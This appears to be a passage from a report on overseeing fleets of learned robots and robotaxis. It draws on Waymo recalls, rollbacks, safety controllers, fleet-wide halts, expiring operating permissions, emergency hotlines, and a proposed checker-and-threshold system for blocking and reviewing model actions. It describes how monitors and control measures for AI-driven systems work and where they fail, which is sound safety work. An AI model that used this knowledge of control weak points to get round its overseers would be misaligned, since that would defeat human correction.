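| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Not disclosed | Complete two weeks before Waymo filed the recall | Too early to tell |

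Waymo's fastest responses were to limit where its cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Software fixes took weeks. In the school bus case, Waymo needed 38 days to identify the problem and decide on a fix, and 18 more to get the fix onto every car. If people took 56 days instead of 24 hours to correct the fault in the earlier example, it would occur about 134 more times in a fleet of 1,000 robots.

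Waymo also released the fix in stages over 12 days. That was sensible, since a hurried update can introduce a new fault, but the cars still waiting for the update kept the old fault. The last of the 12 citations came three days before the release was complete.

### Did the fixes work?

In December 2025 Waymo said the school-bus update had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Eleven months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Coglianese (2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

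Some of those incidents may have had another cause. For example, no update to the driving software could have prevented the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB is still investigating that incident and others in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays.

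The freeway fix has a worse record. It was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, give those zones priority over other hazards and slow down near them. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision. A day after three cars drove into a construction zone, another car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing the traffic.

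On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

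Waymo can change every car within days or weeks, but it has been much less successful at making sure the change solves the problem. Part of the June remedy was to let remote staff do more for a car that had already entered a construction zone, so correcting the shared model didn't remove the need to help individual cars.

### When there is no good version to go back to

Rolling back means reinstalling an earlier version of the software. It can be faster than writing a fix, and engineers don't need to understand the fault first. In the school-bus case, returning to the version from before 20 August would probably have removed the fault, along with any improvements made since.

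Rolling back the software doesn't help if earlier versions have the same fault. Waymo's flood recall and its first freeway recall both cover systems dating back to March 2022, so there was probably no earlier version that handled those situations correctly. Waymo could only restrict where its cars drove while engineers worked on a fix.

To roll back a fleet that learns continuously, the company has to restore the old weights along with the monitor and alarm threshold that match them. It also has to find any bad recordings in the training data, or the next version may learn the same fault again.

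### A simpler controller on every robot

People need time to notice a fault, and until they respond, the robots keep following the model. A company can limit the damage by placing a simpler controller between the model and the motors. The controller checks each movement the model proposes against fixed limits, such as a maximum speed or force, or a minimum distance from people. If the movement breaks a limit, the controller slows the robot or replaces the movement with a safer one.

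The controller has to act early because robots can't stop instantly:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

If a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 0.2 metres before it starts braking and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop. The controller should therefore allow the next movement only if the robot would still have room to stop after making it.

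Engineers can test such a controller far more thoroughly than a learned policy, and it can stay the same when the model changes. Like a monitor, it is more independent if it has its own sensors. But it can enforce only limits that engineers can write down and sensors can measure. Waymo's school-bus filing notes that the cars' systems for avoiding people and collisions worked fully while the cars drove past the buses. A controller that only prevented collisions would also have let the cars pass the buses.

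If the controller rejects everything the model proposes, the robot has to reach its minimal risk condition on its own. A car has to keep driving briefly to find a place to stop out of traffic. If the car's model can't recognise a closed lane, the car might park in one. The fallback should therefore rely as little as possible on the part of the software that has failed, and engineers need to test the fallback separately.

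### When a halt causes more harm than the fault

A company can also order the whole fleet to stop. Suppose 1,000 robots share a fault that causes an accident once every 10,000 robot-hours, and if they all freeze at once, one in 200 will be somewhere dangerous, such as a junction or a doorway people need to escape through. Freezing the fleet would immediately create five dangerous situations, while leaving it running for a day as people work out what to do would cause about 2.4 accidents.

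An orderly halt gives the robots time to find a safe place. If they all take half an hour, the fault causes at most 0.05 further accidents on average. But this is the better choice only if the fault is rare:

| How often the fault strikes | Freeze every robot now | Give robots 30 minutes to park |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 robot-hours | 5 dangerous stops | Up to 0.05 further accidents |
| Once in 10 robot-hours | 5 dangerous stops | Up to 50 further accidents |

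The right kind of stop also depends on the robot. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone, and a drone that hovers in place will soon run out of battery.

For these reasons, a single stop button isn't enough for most fleets. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, suspending rides didn't help cars that were already stuck. Operators need separate commands to refuse new jobs, keep robots out of an area, send them to a safe place and freeze them. They should decide in advance when to use each one.

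### Stopping a robot that has lost contact

An order sent over a network can't reach a robot that has lost its connection, and the network itself may have failed, as passengers suspected in Wuhan. So a robot needs a way to stop without receiving an order.

One solution is to give each robot permission to work that expires unless it is renewed. Suppose the permission lasts ten minutes and a central server renews it every minute. To halt the fleet, the company stops renewing it. Connected robots can receive a stop order immediately, and any robot that has lost contact will stop within ten minutes.

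However, an accidental network failure longer than ten minutes also halts the fleet. A shorter limit would stop disconnected robots sooner, but brief failures would halt the fleet more often. Robots should therefore park when their permission expires, because if they stopped where they were, any long network failure could fill the streets with stationary cars.

People near the robot can also stop or move it if it has physical controls. California's new rules require driverless cars to have a manual override that emergency crews can use, according to Particle News' *California lets police cite AV manufacturers for driverless car violations*. The override matters because remote staff can't always help. San Francisco's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that remote staff sometimes couldn't move a stalled car even when firefighters reached them, KQED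 reported.

### Thirty seconds to reach a person

Firefighters blocked by a driverless car first need someone to answer the phone. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. A dispatcher waited 53 minutes on one call to Waymo during the power cut.

Local emergency officials in California have a related power to electronically order driverless cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the cars then have two minutes to leave. Officials can therefore give one instruction to many cars instead of telephoning about each one.

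Meeting the 30-second limit shouldn't require many people. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times in about five hours during the power cut. If the calls had arrived at random and each had taken five minutes to handle, three people reserved for the hotline could have answered 98% of them immediately. The hotline may need more people than that because police officers and firefighters may also call directly and one emergency can affect several cities, but it needs far fewer than the support centre that handles requests from the cars.

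No company or agency appears to have published figures on how many calls companies have answered within the limit since July. Before the limit took effect, Waymo told a city hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems, according to the local transport authority, SFCTA.

Answering a call is also only the first step towards moving a car. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that a week after the rule took effect, federal regulators told companies that their cars were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and demanded solutions by the end of the month. Those incidents probably happened before the rule took effect. But California still saw a need for stronger incentives in October. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*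 (Moon, 2026) reports that the state announced penalties that month for companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A company could therefore answer every call within 30 seconds and still leave a car in the way for half an hour without facing that penalty.

The state can also act on patterns of bad driving. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that since July, police officers who see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can send a notice to its manufacturer. When every car runs the same software, a notice about one car is useful evidence of how the others may drive.

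### Steering by rules and thresholds

If people can't judge each robot's decisions, they could set the rules that all the robots follow. Waymo's operating limits are the best-tested version of this idea. Engineers can introduce these limits within hours, faster than they could replace the model, and some of the limits work even when the model can't interpret what is in front of the car.

The second advantage depends on how the rule is written. A car can obey "stay off freeways" by checking its map. To obey "don't enter closed lanes", it has to recognise a closed lane, which Waymo's cars failed to do. Rules based on location, time or a weather forecast are therefore more dependable than rules based on what the model perceives, but they also prevent more safe activity. Taking the cars off freeways prevented further closed-lane incidents there, but it also ended all the freeway trips they would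 have completed safely.

*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a system in which one model suggests an action or plan, and a separate checker gives it a safety score and estimates how uncertain that score is. The system also tracks how thoroughly people have audited similar cases. Enforcement software blocks the plan if the score is too low. If the score is too uncertain or similar cases haven't been audited enough, the software blocks or halts the plan and sends the case for review. People set the rules and thresholds and approve new releases, while software agents do much of the routine searching for flaws.

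When reviewers find a new kind of failure, engineers correct the checker with a small patch, without changing the main model. The company can release the patch in stages, watch for side effects and withdraw it if necessary. The design also uses digital signatures to block forged updates, and checks to stop attackers from reinstalling an old, vulnerable version.

This could shorten the weeks Waymo needed for its software fixes, because a small patch is easier to test than a new driving model. But the evidence is still thin. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated the system on a learned checker for movement through space and on a simulated hospital assistant that drafts messages to patients. They had earlier tested a separate checker for robot locomotion, but they haven't run the whole system on a fleet. They acknowledge that they don't yet have evidence for every use they describe.

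A fleet would also make the thresholds harder to set. When the hospital assistant is uncertain, it can hold a message until a clinician reviews it, but an uncertain car may be in the middle of a junction. And if a power cut leaves 800 cars facing the same unfamiliar situation, the same threshold will stop all of them and send 800 cases for review at once.
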